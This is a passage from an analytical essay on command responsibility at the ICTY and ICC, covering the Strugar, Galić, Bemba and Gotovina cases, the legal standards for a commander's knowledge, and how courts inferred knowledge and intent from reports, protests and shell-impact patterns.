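They also found that Strugar had ordered the attack on Srđ but had not ordered this shelling. His order allowed for some artillery fire in support of the infantry, but the gunners went far beyond that. To convict him of ordering the crime, the judges would have needed proof that he knew of a substantial likelihood that his order would lead to it, and they did not find it. This left his responsibility as a superior, which depended on what he knew before the attack began:

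- His forces had shelled the Old Town in October and November without authorisation.
- The battalion nearest to Srđ, under the same Captain Kovačević, had probably taken part in the November shelling, and it again had plenty of artillery.
- Orders not to shell the Old Town had been in force both times and had not worked.
- Nobody had faced any consequences for disobeying them.

Strugar had learned some of this from European Community monitors, who wrote to him on 9 November about shells falling in the Old Town. Admiral Miodrag Jokić, his immediate subordinate, had looked into the November shelling and asked him to remove two officers, but Strugar did not approve the request.

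In its full trial judgment, the ICTY (2005) described the danger at this stage as "a real and obvious prospect" and "a risk that was not slight or remote". The judges nevertheless thought the law required more, because Article 7(3) refers to subordinates who are "about to" commit crimes. Strugar had no information that his gunners planned to shell the Old Town, and the judges doubted that he would have learned anything new from further investigation. They called the assessment finely balanced, but found that he did not yet have reason to know.

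The judges concluded that only from about seven in the morning was Strugar on notice of a "clear and strong risk" that his artillery was repeating its earlier crimes. At that time General Veljko Kadijević, the federal defence secretary, told him that the European monitors had protested about the shelling of Dubrovnik. The monitors had complained to almost the highest level in Belgrade, and had done so before sunrise, when the infantry had not yet reached Srđ. Strugar could have contacted Kovačević directly or sent a staff officer by road to look, and he could have given an express order to spare the Old Town.

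Strugar ordered a ceasefire for 11:15, but the order reached only some of the units, and the soldiers on Srđ fought on until after two in the afternoon. The judges convicted him of failing to stop the shelling and failing to punish anyone for it, and sentenced him to eight years in prison.

The prosecution appealed against the finding that Strugar's responsibility began only at seven. It argued that superiors can hardly ever be certain beforehand that their troops will commit a crime, so a test close to certainty would make the duty to prevent crimes almost meaningless. It also objected to borrowing the "substantial likelihood" standard from the law on ordering. It said that a commander who knows of a substantial likelihood of crimes should not give the order at all. If the duty to take precautions began only at that same level of risk, a commander could give a slightly less dangerous order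 and take no precautions. Strugar's lawyers replied that the trial judges had considered all the circumstances, and that treating the earlier shelling as sufficient notice would make liability automatic.

The ICTY appeal judges agreed with the prosecution that the trial judges had wrongly required notice of a strong risk. Information is enough if it alerts the superior to a risk that crimes *might* follow and is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The risk that was "not slight or remote" met that test, so the appeal judges moved the start of Strugar's responsibility back to midnight.

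The appeal judges also thought Strugar should have checked whether his subordinates properly understood the order to attack Srđ, and whether they were inclined to obey the existing ban on shelling the Old Town. He could have done that the evening before. The trial judges had instead imagined him searching for a plan to shell the Old Town and finding none.

The ruling did not change Strugar's sentence, according to the ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Expands the Scope of Strugar’s Responsibility for Dubrovnik Shelling* (2008), because the trial judges had already taken the damage from the early hours into account. The appeal judges did reduce it to seven and a half years, because his health was failing.

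They did not set a minimum level of risk. Every commander knows that some soldier somewhere might commit a crime, and if that were enough, command responsibility would become strict liability, which the *Čelebići* judges had ruled out. The limit has to come from the requirement that the information be alarming, and from the rule in *Bagilishema* that it must concern the superior's own troops. Strugar's case was well over any such limit, since the same unit under the same captain had probably done the same thing less than a month earlier.

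### Article 28 and the duty to find out

The Rome Statute dropped the phrase "had reason to know." Under Article 28(a), military commanders are responsible if they knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing crimes or about to do so. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze (2016) point out in *Command Responsibility*, a guide for legal practitioners, that earlier statutes did not contain this causal requirement.

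Article 28(b) has a separate test for other superiors, such as government ministers. They are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and the crimes must have concerned activities within their responsibility and control. A general may therefore be guilty for overlooking an ambiguous warning, which would not be enough to convict a minister.

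This split came from the American delegation at the 1998 Rome conference. According to Amnesty International, earlier drafts applied "should have known" to all superiors. The American representative called this a negligence standard and considered it inappropriate for civilians, but thought it justified for a military commander because he "was in charge of an inherently lethal force". Other delegations widely supported the American proposal.

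Amnesty used this history in 2009, when ICC judges were considering the charges against the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba. It argued that Article 28(a) obliges commanders to find out what their troops are doing. In ordinary English, a person who "should have known" something has failed to obtain information they ought to have had. No delegation in Rome had disputed the American description. Amnesty also argued from the Statute's aim of preventing crimes. The ICTY's test assumes that reports will reach the commander, whereas a duty to find out gives commanders a reason to make sure reports reach them. A commander who set up an effective reporting system and still did not hear of a crime would go free.

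The pre-trial judges agreed. O'Sullivan quotes their conclusion that commanders have "an active duty" to secure knowledge of their troops' conduct, regardless of what information was available at the time. On this reading, a commander who was merely negligent in failing to acquire that knowledge can be guilty.

In the Appeals Chamber, Judges Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison read the same words more narrowly. In their opinion, "should have known" requires at least an "awareness that something is going on", though not clear and dependable information about what it is. This reading gives more weight to the phrase "owing to the circumstances at the time", which suggests that something in the situation has to prompt the inquiry. It also fits the rule that judges must interpret crimes strictly. Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji went further and required a wilful failure of control that amounts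 to conniving at the crimes or condoning them. The court acquitted Bemba in 2018 because the trial judges had erred in assessing the measures he took, so it did not settle the question.

Amnesty has the better textual argument, because the drafters knew the ICTY's wording and chose something else. Eboe-Osuji's standard, taken at face value, would also make it harder to convict a general than a minister, the reverse of what the drafters intended. The reading by Van den Wyngaert and Morrison is harder to dismiss, because the evidence that "should have known" means negligence comes largely from one delegation's statement. Nobody contradicted that statement, but this is weaker evidence than a definition in the Statute would have been.

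The choice matters for the general with no reporting system. The ICTY would acquit him. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison would too, unless he had sensed that something was wrong, but the pre-trial judges of 2009 could convict him. Strugar would probably have had the required state of mind under either ICC reading. Prosecutors might then also have to show that the shelling resulted from his failure of control, and the judges in Bemba's appeal disagreed about this. Two would have required a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crime or changed how it happened, while Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought the prosecution need not prove causation.

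### Guilt without guilty knowledge

Strugar was convicted of attacking civilians and destroying cultural property, although the judges did not find that he intended either. O'Sullivan explains that results like this trouble criminal lawyers because of the culpability principle, under which people should be guilty of a crime only if they had a personal connection to it and a blameworthy state of mind. A superior may lack both. Failing to punish a murder cannot contribute to it, because the murder is already over.

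The mismatch is greatest for crimes that require a special purpose. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so convicting a careless commander of it looks like a conviction for genocide by negligence. The Rwanda tribunal reduced the mismatch by requiring that the superior knew, or had reason to know, of the subordinates' genocidal intent, though the superior does not have to share it.

Defenders of the doctrine answer that superiors are responsible for their own failures. Amann, in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down*, quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's view that command responsibility "is all about dereliction of duty". The judges who sentenced Strugar took this approach. They told him that they were punishing him for failing to stop the shelling and to discipline those responsible, not for ordering the attack. This justifies the sentence better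 than it justifies the conviction, which was still for attacking civilians.

Amann also argues that it is fair to hold commanders to a duty they accepted when they took charge of people whom the law permits to kill. Quoting the scholar Roger Clark, she adds that requiring actual knowledge would be "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil". O'Sullivan takes this point about incentives seriously but replies that a conviction may be useful without being deserved. Amann's argument that commanders accepted the duty is stronger, since it concerns something they chose to do. But it supports punishing a careless commander for neglecting that duty more clearly than it supports convicting the commander of murder.

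Darryl Robinson, whose work O'Sullivan discusses, suggests comparing superiors with accomplices instead of with the people who carried out the crime. Courts can already convict accomplices who knew of the perpetrator's special purpose but did not share it, so the comparison makes the doctrine look less unusual. But accomplices generally have to know what they are assisting, and many lawyers consider negligence too low a standard even for accomplices.

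These replies support the ICTY's test better than they support an active duty to find out. Strugar had warnings about his own artillery and chose not to ask questions, which is blameworthy even if he hoped the gunners would behave. A duty to find out can also apply to a commander who received no warning. That commander may have run a headquarters badly, but this is much less serious than sharing responsibility for a massacre.

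O'Sullivan would solve this problem by making the superior's failure a serious crime in its own right. A commander who failed to supervise the troops would be guilty of dereliction of duty, and one who helped them commit crimes would still be guilty as an accomplice. She accepts that this is not the current law. Article 28 makes commanders responsible for crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction, and as Eboe-Osuji noted, dereliction of duty is not one of them, so the member states would probably have to amend the Statute.

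## Proving what the commander was told

Whichever test applies, the prosecution has to prove what information existed and connect it to one person. Commanders rarely confess or sign documents that record their troops' crimes, so prosecutors usually build the proof in stages. They show that the crimes happened and how visible they were, that news of them reached a headquarters and then the commander, and that he understood it to be about his own troops. A gap at any stage can lead to an acquittal.

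Sometimes one witness covers several stages. The Case Matrix Network reproduces a former detainee's testimony against Milorad Krnojelac, a prison warden in eastern Bosnia. The detainee said he had told Krnojelac that prisoners could hear beatings in the administrative building, and that Krnojelac replied that he had no authority over that part of the prison. The judges believed the detainee and rejected Krnojelac's denial. But they would not rely on another man, who had only overheard two relatives discussing what one of them had said to Krnojelac.

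### Twelve factors

Without direct evidence that a superior knew of the crimes, judges may infer it from the circumstances, but they may not presume it. Judges at the ICTY and the Rwanda tribunal used a list of twelve factors that a UN Commission of Experts had drawn up in 1994. The table groups these factors and gives the usual reason each one matters.

| Factor | Why it bears on knowledge |
|---|---|
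| Number and scope of the illegal acts, and how widespread they were | One murder can escape notice, but hundreds across a whole sector are hard to hide |
| Type of act | People at headquarters can hear the shelling of a city, but not a beating in a cell |
| Period over which they occurred | A longer period gives reports more time to arrive |
| Number and type of troops, and the logistics | Large units and heavy weapons need orders and supplies from above |
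| Officers and staff involved | Those who took part may also have briefed the commander |
| Method used in similar acts | The same method in several units suggests an instruction or a known practice |
| Tempo of operations | A fast advance can outrun its own reporting, while a static siege rarely does |
| Location of the acts | Headquarters learns less about remote places |
| Location of the commander | A commander close to the crimes may see or hear them himself |

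Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, argued on appeal that the commission's report rested on assumptions and superficial information. The ICTY appeal judges replied that the report's factors are prompts rather than findings of fact, and that a court may use them alongside other factors but is not bound by them.

A commander's location can be strong evidence of what he knew. Tihomir Blaškić, the Bosnian Croat commander, had his headquarters in the Hotel Vitez, at most 100 metres from a cultural centre where his side held Muslim detainees. On one day in April 1993, 247 detainees stood in front of the hotel. According to the rulings in the Case Matrix Network, the appeal judges could not accept that he was unaware of them. To find that he also knew of their mistreatment, the judges needed further evidence, such as his conversation with a Red Cross observer about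 detainees being made to dig trenches. When the commander is further away, the prosecution needs more evidence of other kinds.

Blaškić also argued that he had acted once he learned of unlawful detention, and he did get some detainees released by 30 April. The judges took this as proof that he knew of the detention by then. Any response proves that a commander received the news, but the law punishes commanders for failing to respond, so the risk comes from doing too little.

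### The only reasonable inference

Guilt must be the only reasonable inference, so judges consider the other explanations that fit the evidence and ask whether any of them is reasonable given everything else the prosecution has proved.

Suppose UN officers send forty complaints about sniping to a general's headquarters. He may have read them and ignored them, he may have taken them for enemy propaganda, or his staff may have thrown them away before he saw them. If he answered some of the complaints, that rules out the explanation that his staff threw them away. It is harder to rule out that he didn't believe them, but the prosecution might show that he never checked any of them, or that the sniping stopped whenever he was under pressure to stop it. Even if he honestly disbelieved them, forty complaints may have given him reason to know about the sniping, because they called for an inquiry.

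Galić argued that a court cannot infer a state of mind and that the prosecution must prove it "in a clear manner". The ICTY appeal judges rejected this and held that a conviction may in principle rest on circumstantial evidence alone.

### The reporting system in Galić's corps

The ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the summary that the presiding judge read out in court, records 171 witnesses, 1,268 exhibits and 15 expert reports. Galić admitted that he had commanded the Sarajevo Romanija Corps, a force of about 18,000, but his lawyers denied that he knew of any crimes. They argued that nobody could assume he knew about an incident without details of what happened, where and when, and that the Muslim side had used the media to create a false picture of the siege.

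The ICTY trial judges first established how information normally moved through the corps. Much of the evidence came from Galić's own officers, who testified for the defence. Senior officers met at headquarters in the Lukavica barracks at seven every morning and seven every evening, and Galić usually chaired. Brigade commanders read out written reports on supplies, morale and enemy activity. Headquarters and the brigades also had telephone and radio links. Galić toured the front as well, and one officer counted about ten inspections of the Ilidža Brigade alone.

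This testimony described a professional army, which also made it harder to argue that bad news had not reached the commander. The judges held that it takes less evidence to prove knowledge when a commander heads a disciplined force with an established reporting system than when his authority is informal. They did not lower the standard of proof, but a working reporting system makes it less plausible that the commander never heard about the crimes.

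The ICTY judges also needed to know whether the firing followed orders, since soldiers who shot at civilians on their own initiative might have hidden it. They recorded that Carl Harding, a UN artillery officer, described a bombardment on 31 October 1992 that began at exactly ten in the morning and stopped at exactly four in the afternoon. On 7 December, at about eight in the evening, Serb forces threatened to shell the city again unless the other side stopped shelling Lukavica, and had started by half past nine.

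Other evidence of central control was weaker. One UN officer remembered two quiet months in the summer of 1993, during talks in Geneva, and took them as a sign that somebody was restraining the gunners. Another remembered heavier fire during negotiations and saw it as deliberate pressure. Both may have been right about different weeks, but a theory that explains both more shelling and less is hard to test. A senior observer had heard, without proof, that drunken soldiers fired a barrage at the Serbian New Year. The timed bombardment and the threat are more convincing because they tie the firing to a decision at a particular hour.

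The judges concluded that the chain of command strictly controlled both sniping and shelling. This made it much less likely that the corps commander was unaware of what his snipers and gunners were doing. Strict control did not by itself prove a crime, since an army may also control lawful fire closely.

### The protests and Galić's answers

The most important evidence came from people who had complained to Galić in person. Christian Bergeron, a UN staff officer, told the ICTY judges that he had met Galić at least 25 times. Bergeron typically listed the shellings, sniping incidents and casualties since their last meeting, and he often mentioned that snipers were killing women, children and elderly people. General Abdel-Razek, who commanded the UN forces in the sector until February 1993, complained regularly about the shelling of the city, including a hospital. An officer who testified as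 Witness W met Galić just under ten times and protested at most of those meetings. Galić also heard about the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja, one of the incidents in the indictment.

With testimony like this, the prosecution does not have to prove that a message reached the commander, because the witness delivered it himself. The witnesses had also held different posts at different times, and each described his own conversations.

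Galić's answers were evidence too. Patrick Henneberry, a UN military observer, testified that in December 1992 Galić confirmed to him that the aim was to destroy the city or rid it of Muslims. Michael Carswell, another observer, recalled that Galić justified the firing as a defence of the Serbian homeland. On other occasions Galić denied that his troops were involved, blamed the other side or promised an investigation. An admission is the strongest evidence, although these depended on witnesses' memories of conversations about ten years earlier. Even his denials help to prove that he had heard the accusations.

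James Fraser, a UN representative, noticed that sniping decreased for a while after he met Galić in 1994. This could have been a coincidence, since the fire rose and fell anyway. But other officers also saw firing stop after they complained to Galić's staff, which makes coincidence a less plausible explanation.

One of Galić's answers was more ambiguous. When Abdel-Razek complained about fire at people crossing the airport tarmac, Galić said he would keep stopping the crossings by all means. He seemed to suspect that some of the movements were military. On appeal, he argued that he had only been enforcing an agreement that nobody could cross. The ICTY appeal judges answered that the trial judges had used Abdel-Razek's evidence only to prove that Abdel-Razek had protested. That does not quite match the trial judgment, which later lists the exchange among Galić's admissions that he was targeting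 civilians.

### Complaints to his staff

Many more complaints went to Galić's subordinates, especially Major Inđić, who handled the corps' relations with the UN and had an office close to Galić's. Inđić first told the ICTY judges that he had never received a specific protest saying that snipers or shells had killed civilians, but later said he had received about a hundred protests about sniper fire. He considered most of them incomplete because a proper protest had to include the time, the place, the direction of fire, the type of weapon and the consequences. Another defence witness considered the protests unspecific because they did not name the casualties.

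According to Henneberry's testimony, Major Inđić had been franker during the war and had repeatedly admitted to him that shelling civilians was wrong but was part of the corps' plan. Henneberry's superior remembered him being upset after such a conversation.

The prosecution still had to show that the complaints had reached Galić from Inđić. Inđić said that he had passed them to the corps command. An officer who testified as DP35 recalled Galić raising protests at briefings and taking them seriously. DP35 meant this as praise, but it was also evidence that the protests had reached Galić. The trial judges had "no doubt" that Galić's subordinates had informed him.

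Galić insisted on appeal that his subordinates had never told him of any unlawful conduct. The ICTY appeal judges upheld the trial judges' inference that they had, because extensive evidence showed that the reporting system worked and because the trial judges had allowed for the possibility that he did not know about every crime.

The ICTY trial judges did not accept that the complaints had been too vague to act on. The corps could investigate when it wanted to. When shells hit a French UN camp in Sarajevo in 1993, an observer used the craters to trace the fire and raised the matter with Galić's chief of staff. A colonel at the meeting denied responsibility, but about a week later the headquarters admitted it in a letter and said it had punished the officer in charge. The judges found no case, however, in which the corps had punished anyone for attacking civilians.

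The French complaint included the kind of detail Inđić said he needed, which supports his argument to some extent. But the corps could have gathered such details itself by asking its own gunners what they had fired at. The judges concluded that the lack of response showed, at least, a deliberate intent to let the situation continue.

### Media reports and ammunition

Press coverage played a smaller part. In February 1994, DP35 was on duty at headquarters when he heard on the radio that corps fire had caused casualties in Dobrinja. The chief of staff formed a team to check the story, but the team did not confirm it. The ICTY judges treated this as evidence that news reports reached the corps command, whether or not the reports were accurate. An accusation is harder to dismiss when both journalists and UN officers make it, but these two sources were not fully independent, because Abdel-Razek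 had based his complaints partly on media reports.

The inference from ammunition use was the most indirect. Galić had about half as many soldiers as the Bosnian army facing him, so he relied on his artillery. Richard Mole, the senior UN observer in the city in late 1992, testified that a commander in that position would watch its use closely, because someone had to record the ammunition fired each day and replace it. The judges concluded that Galić knew the rate of fire, and that it was higher than regular military operations required. They gave this as one reason for inferring that he knew of the crimes.

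In that part of the judgment, the trial judges relied on testimony that such records must have existed, without citing the records themselves. They also gave no figure for how much ammunition a lawful campaign would have used. Galić objected that a rate of fire cannot show whether the targets were lawful. He was right about the ammunition evidence taken alone, but the ICTY appeal judges answered that it had been only one factor among others.

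### What the judges concluded about Galić

The ICTY trial judges found beyond reasonable doubt that Galić was fully aware of the unlawful sniping and shelling. They added that he could have remained ignorant only by deliberately refusing to look at information readily available to him.

The majority convicted him of ordering the attacks, which required more than proof that he knew about them. They inferred the orders from the circumstances as a whole, including his failure to stop the attacks or punish anyone. The ICTY appeal judges accepted this, holding that a commander's inaction can be evidence that he gave an order, although he cannot give one by doing nothing.

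Judge Rafael Nieto-Navia disagreed at an earlier step, because he did not think the corps had waged a campaign against civilians throughout the period. He doubted the evidence on eight of 23 sniping incidents and three of five shellings. He also argued that a competent army that had targeted civilians for 23 months would have caused many more casualties in a city of 340,000, and that monthly casualties had fallen significantly. According to the ICTY summary, he had expected his two colleagues to treat his reasonable doubts as enough to defeat an allegation, but they did not, because the tribunal decides by majority. Two of three judges can therefore hold that their inference is the only reasonable one even when the third draws a different inference from the evidence.

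### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

Galić's headquarters was within range of the fighting, but Jean-Pierre Bemba was in another country for most of the time his troops were committing crimes. He led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, based in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. From October 2002 to March 2003, its soldiers fought in the Central African Republic to help President Ange-Félix Patassé put down a rebellion. In March 2016, ICC trial judges convicted Bemba as their commander for murder, rape and pillaging.

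The trial judges found that Jean-Pierre Bemba had actual knowledge of the crimes. He was in direct contact with field commanders by radio and satellite phone and received regular reports from his military and intelligence services. International radio stations broadcast accusations against his soldiers, and he discussed such reports with senior colleagues. He also visited the Central African Republic during the operation. In January 2003 he wrote to the UN's representative there about the accusations, and his movement set up inquiries and put some soldiers on trial.

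These responses helped to prove that Bemba knew of the accusations, just as Blaškić's release of detainees had helped to prove what Blaškić knew. But they were also the core of Bemba's defence, because he argued that he had taken the measures the law required. He added that he had asked the Central African prime minister to investigate, and that his movement had limited power to investigate in a foreign country.

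In June 2018 the ICC Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) rests on the measures he took, not on what he knew. The majority held that a court cannot simply compare the crimes with a list of things the commander might have done, but must identify what he should have done in the actual circumstances. He does not have to try every conceivable measure, and measures are not inadequate merely because he wanted to protect his troops' reputation. The majority also held that a court must judge the measures by which crimes the commander knew or should have known about, and when.

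Two of the three majority judges, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, went further in *Separate opinion*, calling the findings on Bemba's knowledge imprecise and insufficiently supported by evidence. They also criticized the trial judges' use of evidence more generally. For example, they traced the finding that the attack on civilians was widespread through two other parts of the judgment to a short passage with a very long footnote. Many of the items in the footnote were hearsay, often anonymous. Others were unsworn statements of a few lines, taken by a local magistrate from people who never appeared before the court. The two judges could find only seven witnesses who spoke directly about the number of crimes, and most of that testimony was hearsay too.

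This criticism was about the scale of the crimes, but it also affects proof of knowledge, because scale is one of the twelve factors. Judges who are unsure how many crimes the soldiers committed cannot infer much from the number about what the commander knew.

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison also objected that the trial judges had counted senior officers' failure to control their troops as evidence of a policy to attack civilians. They thought incompetence, cowardice or indifference could explain the failure equally well. The same explanations were possible in Galić's case, where the judges inferred deliberate intent from his headquarters' lack of response. But those judges also had testimony about his admissions and about firing that stopped after complaints.

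### The dispute over weighing evidence

Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański dissented and would have upheld Bemba's conviction. They objected that the majority had abandoned the deference appeal judges usually show to a trial court, which has heard the witnesses itself. Critics of the acquittal have made the same complaint.

Under the majority's approach, the appellant only has to identify a source of doubt, and the ICC appeal judges must overturn any finding that they can reasonably call into doubt. Galić faced a considerably harder test, because he had to show that no reasonable court could have reached the finding. The inference that his staff had passed on the complaints was upheld under that test, but it might not have been under the ICC's. Even then, the direct protests would probably have been enough to uphold the overall finding that he knew.

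Van den Wyngaert and Morrison admit that their strict approach may free some guilty people, and they accept this as a consequence of a fair process. They also anticipate the objection that they assessed the evidence piece by piece instead of as a whole, and reply that several weak arguments can never "combine into a strong reason" for accepting a claim.

Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent of each other. Suppose each of five pieces is three times as likely to exist if the commander knew of the crimes as if he did not. Starting from even odds, five independent pieces give odds of 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.6%. If all five repeat the same rumour, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. Courts do not calculate guilt this way, but the arithmetic shows why the origin of the evidence can matter more than the amount.

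The two judges' argument about the footnote itself is stronger, because they found that several of its references went back to essentially the same source. The protests to Galić were much closer to being independent of one another.

### Common gaps in the evidence

Prosecutors sometimes prove that information existed but not that the commander received it. Théoneste Bagosora was a senior official in Rwanda's defence ministry during the 1994 genocide. The trial judges noted that UN observers had been reporting killings by soldiers, and found it "difficult to accept" that Bagosora was not receiving similar reports. According to the Case Matrix Network, the Appeals Chamber dismissed this inference as speculation in 2011. The rest of the evidence concerned crimes in the capital, Kigali, so it could not show that Bagosora had reason to know that soldiers would commit crimes in the town of Gisenyi.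 The inference about Galić's staff was similar, but in his case the prosecution had proved how reports travelled through the corps, and several officers had described how the corps handled complaints.

A commander may also receive many reports that don't mention crimes. Bruno Stojić headed the defence department of the Bosnian Croat authorities, and his intelligence services informed him about military operations around the town of Prozor. The trial judges found no evidence that they had also told him about the crimes committed there from late October 1992 onwards. The judges did not infer from his knowledge of the operations that he knew about the crimes.

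Vague notice can be enough to prove that a superior had reason to know of crimes, because he does not need the details of any particular crime, as the ICTY appeal judges reiterated in Galić's case. But it is much weaker proof that he actually knew of a specific attack. Prosecutors also need to show when he received a complaint, since a protest he received in March cannot show what he knew in January.

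Rank alone does not prove knowledge either. The judges who tried Zlatko Aleksovski, who ran a prison in central Bosnia, called a superior's position a significant indication that he knew of his subordinates' crimes, but added that its weight depends on how near he was to the crimes in place and time. The Case Matrix Network lists superior position under the heading "Not sufficient". A general has more ways of learning about crimes than a captain, but he also has more people between himself and the soldiers. One of Galić's brigade commanders testified that even he could not possibly know about every incident in his area.

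Missing records can make each of these problems worse. Inđić told the ICTY judges that 95% of the protests from UN observers and battalion liaison officers were verbal, and that nobody on his side kept a record of them. He remembered only about fifty written protests from the UN's sector command during the whole period. The prosecution could fill the gap because the UN officers had written their own reports and could testify. If the prosecution had needed to rely on the corps' own files, missing or destroyed records would probably have helped Galić, because the prosecution has the burden of proof.

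Even a surviving document can be hard to interpret. The prosecution produced an order from Blaškić, dated 22 May 1993, in which he worried that the international community would find out that a sniper had killed a Muslim prisoner who was digging trenches. The order suggested that he wanted to hide such deaths. But someone had deleted a paragraph of the original and written *ovo ne*, "this not", beside it. According to the Case Matrix Network excerpt, the appeal judges could not conclude, because of that note, that Blaškić had intended to distort news of any later deaths.

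## Inferring intent from where the shells fell

Much of the evidence against Galić came from people who had complained to him in person. The case against Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, depended far more on physical evidence. ICTY trial judges inferred from where his army's shells had landed what the gunners had aimed at, then what his orders meant, and finally what he intended. They convicted him in 2011. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2012 by three votes to two, largely because no evidence supported the distance the trial judges had used to sort the shells.

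### The attack on Knin

On 4 August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina, a largely Serb region that had proclaimed itself a republic. Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation, which included the attack on Knin, the Krajina's capital. The ICTY's trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Ivan Čermak and Mladen Markač* (2011), records that the Croatian army fired at least 600 projectiles into the town that day and at least 300 the next. It used 130-millimetre guns 25 to 27 kilometres away and rocket launchers 18 to 20 kilometres away. Only 50 to 150 Serb soldiers and police were in Knin when the attack began, but they included part of the Serb army's main staff.

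The judges had two records of what Gotovina had said beforehand. At a planning meeting at Brioni on 31 July, he told Croatia's leaders that if an order came to strike Knin, "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours". On 2 August he ordered his artillery to hit the enemy's front line, command posts, communications centres and firing positions, and to put Knin and the towns of Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire".

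Witnesses disagreed about what the order of 2 August meant. Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery, testified that it referred to targets inside the towns that the army had already selected and plotted. Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery officer and expert witness, thought gunners might read it as permission to fire at random. Geoffrey Corn, a law-of-war expert for the defence, thought it was open to several interpretations. The judges looked at where the shells had landed to decide between these readings.

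### Circles around the targets

The ICTY trial judges began by identifying the places in Knin that the Croatian army could lawfully have fired at. They accepted ten, including the Serb army's headquarters, two barracks, the police station, a road junction and the home of Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb leader. They gave the gunners the benefit of the doubt about several. For instance, there was evidence that the Serbs planned to make weapons parts at a factory called TVIK, but not that production had started. The judges accepted that the Croatian army could still have considered the factory a military objective in good faith.

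They then had to decide how far a shell could land from its target and still count as a miss. Three witnesses had given estimates:

- Konings described a comparable 155-millimetre gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. Factors internal to the gun could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range, and external factors such as wind and air temperature could each add 18 to 60 metres.
- Rajčić estimated an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance for a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres.
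- Andrew Leslie, a UN officer in Knin with long artillery experience, said that landing within 400 metres on the first shot would be acceptable, for both the guns and the rocket launchers.

The judges noted that Leslie had not appeared as an artillery expert and had not explained which sources of error he had considered. They also said they lacked detailed evidence on the factors Konings had listed. They nevertheless settled on 200 metres. If a projectile landed within that distance of an identified target, they treated the army as having deliberately fired at that target.

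The impacts they found elsewhere in Knin were as follows.

| Place | Projectiles | Distance from the nearest identified target |
|---|---|---|
| Near the European monitors' building | About 40 | About 300 m |
| A house | At least 1 | About 300 m |
| Field in front of the UN compound | At least 3 | The nearby sites on the target lists were ones the army said it had not fired at |
| Eastern edge of town, near a railway fuel store | At least 1 | About 350 m |
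| Near the hospital | At least 4 | About 450 m |
| Near the cemetery | At least 1 | About 700 m |

At least 50 projectiles therefore landed outside the circles. The judges gave no total for those inside. They found that shells had landed within 200 metres of the various targets, but they could establish the exact point of impact for only some of the 900 or more projectiles.

The trial judges concluded that the 50 shells were too many, too far from any target and too widely spread around the town to be errors. One artillery unit had also twice reported firing at Knin, or its general area, without naming a target. Because a shell had hit a police car, the judges considered whether the gunners had been aiming at vehicles. They found little sign of military traffic where the 50 shells landed and no proof that Croatian observers could see into the town.

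The judges therefore rejected Rajčić's explanation and read the order literally, as an instruction to treat whole towns as targets. They found support in the impressions of witnesses who had been in Knin, and in twelve shells the army had fired at Martić's apartment building between 7:30 and 8 in the morning. Rajčić had acknowledged that the chance of hitting Martić was very slight. The judges considered the risk to civilians excessive and took the attack as a sign that the army cared little about them.

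The judges made similar findings about the other three towns and held that Gotovina had taken part in a joint criminal enterprise (a shared plan to commit crimes) to remove the Serb population from the Krajina permanently. They sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

The judges used the 200-metre circle both to clear the gunners of suspicion over every shell that landed inside it and to treat every shell outside it as suspicious. A rough figure is acceptable for the first purpose if it is generous. But even if all shells within 200 metres of a barracks were meant for the barracks, it doesn't follow that a shell 300 metres away was meant for something else. To conclude that, the judges needed to know how often these weapons missed by 300 metres.

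### Why the radius mattered

All five appeal judges agreed in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) that the 200-metre standard was an error. They found that the trial judges had adopted a margin of error "not linked to any evidence" and had not explained how they arrived at it. Konings had said that errors grow with distance, and the guns fired from 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres further away than the gun in his example. Both he and Rajčić had said that the rocket launchers covered a wider area than the guns, yet the trial judges used the same radius for both weapons. They also used it for all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres. For Obrovac, they had not established which weapons the army used or where it had placed them.

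An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on such a choice. Suppose investigators measure the distance from each of 100 impacts in a town to the nearest military objective. Forty are within 100 metres, 30 are between 100 and 200, 15 between 200 and 300, ten between 300 and 400, and five beyond 400. The table's second column shows how many impacts remain unexplained at each radius.

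The last two columns show how many shells would have landed outside by chance if the gunners had aimed every one at a military objective. They are based on the assumption that errors scatter evenly in all directions in a bell-shaped pattern. If half of all shells land within *m* metres of the target, the share landing more than *r* metres away is 0.5 raised to the power (*r*/*m*)².

| Radius | Unexplained impacts | Expected by chance if half the shells land within 100 m | Expected by chance if half land within 200 m |
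|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60% | 50% | 84% |
| 200 m | 30% | 6% | 50% |
| 300 m | 15% | Under 1% | 21% |
| 400 m | 5% | Under 1% | 6% |

At a radius of 200 metres, 30% of the impacts are unexplained. If the guns were accurate, that is about five times what chance would produce, so somebody was probably aiming elsewhere. If they were inaccurate, chance alone would produce more than that. Judges cannot tell which is true unless they know how accurate the guns were.

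The real figures were also sensitive to the radius. About 41 of the 50 stray projectiles in Knin landed roughly 300 metres from a target, so a radius slightly larger than 300 metres would have included most of them. Gotovina's lawyers told the ICTY appeal judges that only 13 of the identified impacts would fall outside a 400-metre radius, and the prosecution did not dispute the figure.

About 40 of those projectiles also landed near the same building. If one crew had used a wrong setting and kept firing, a single mistake could explain many of the 40. Counting them as 40 separate signs of intent would then greatly overstate the evidence.

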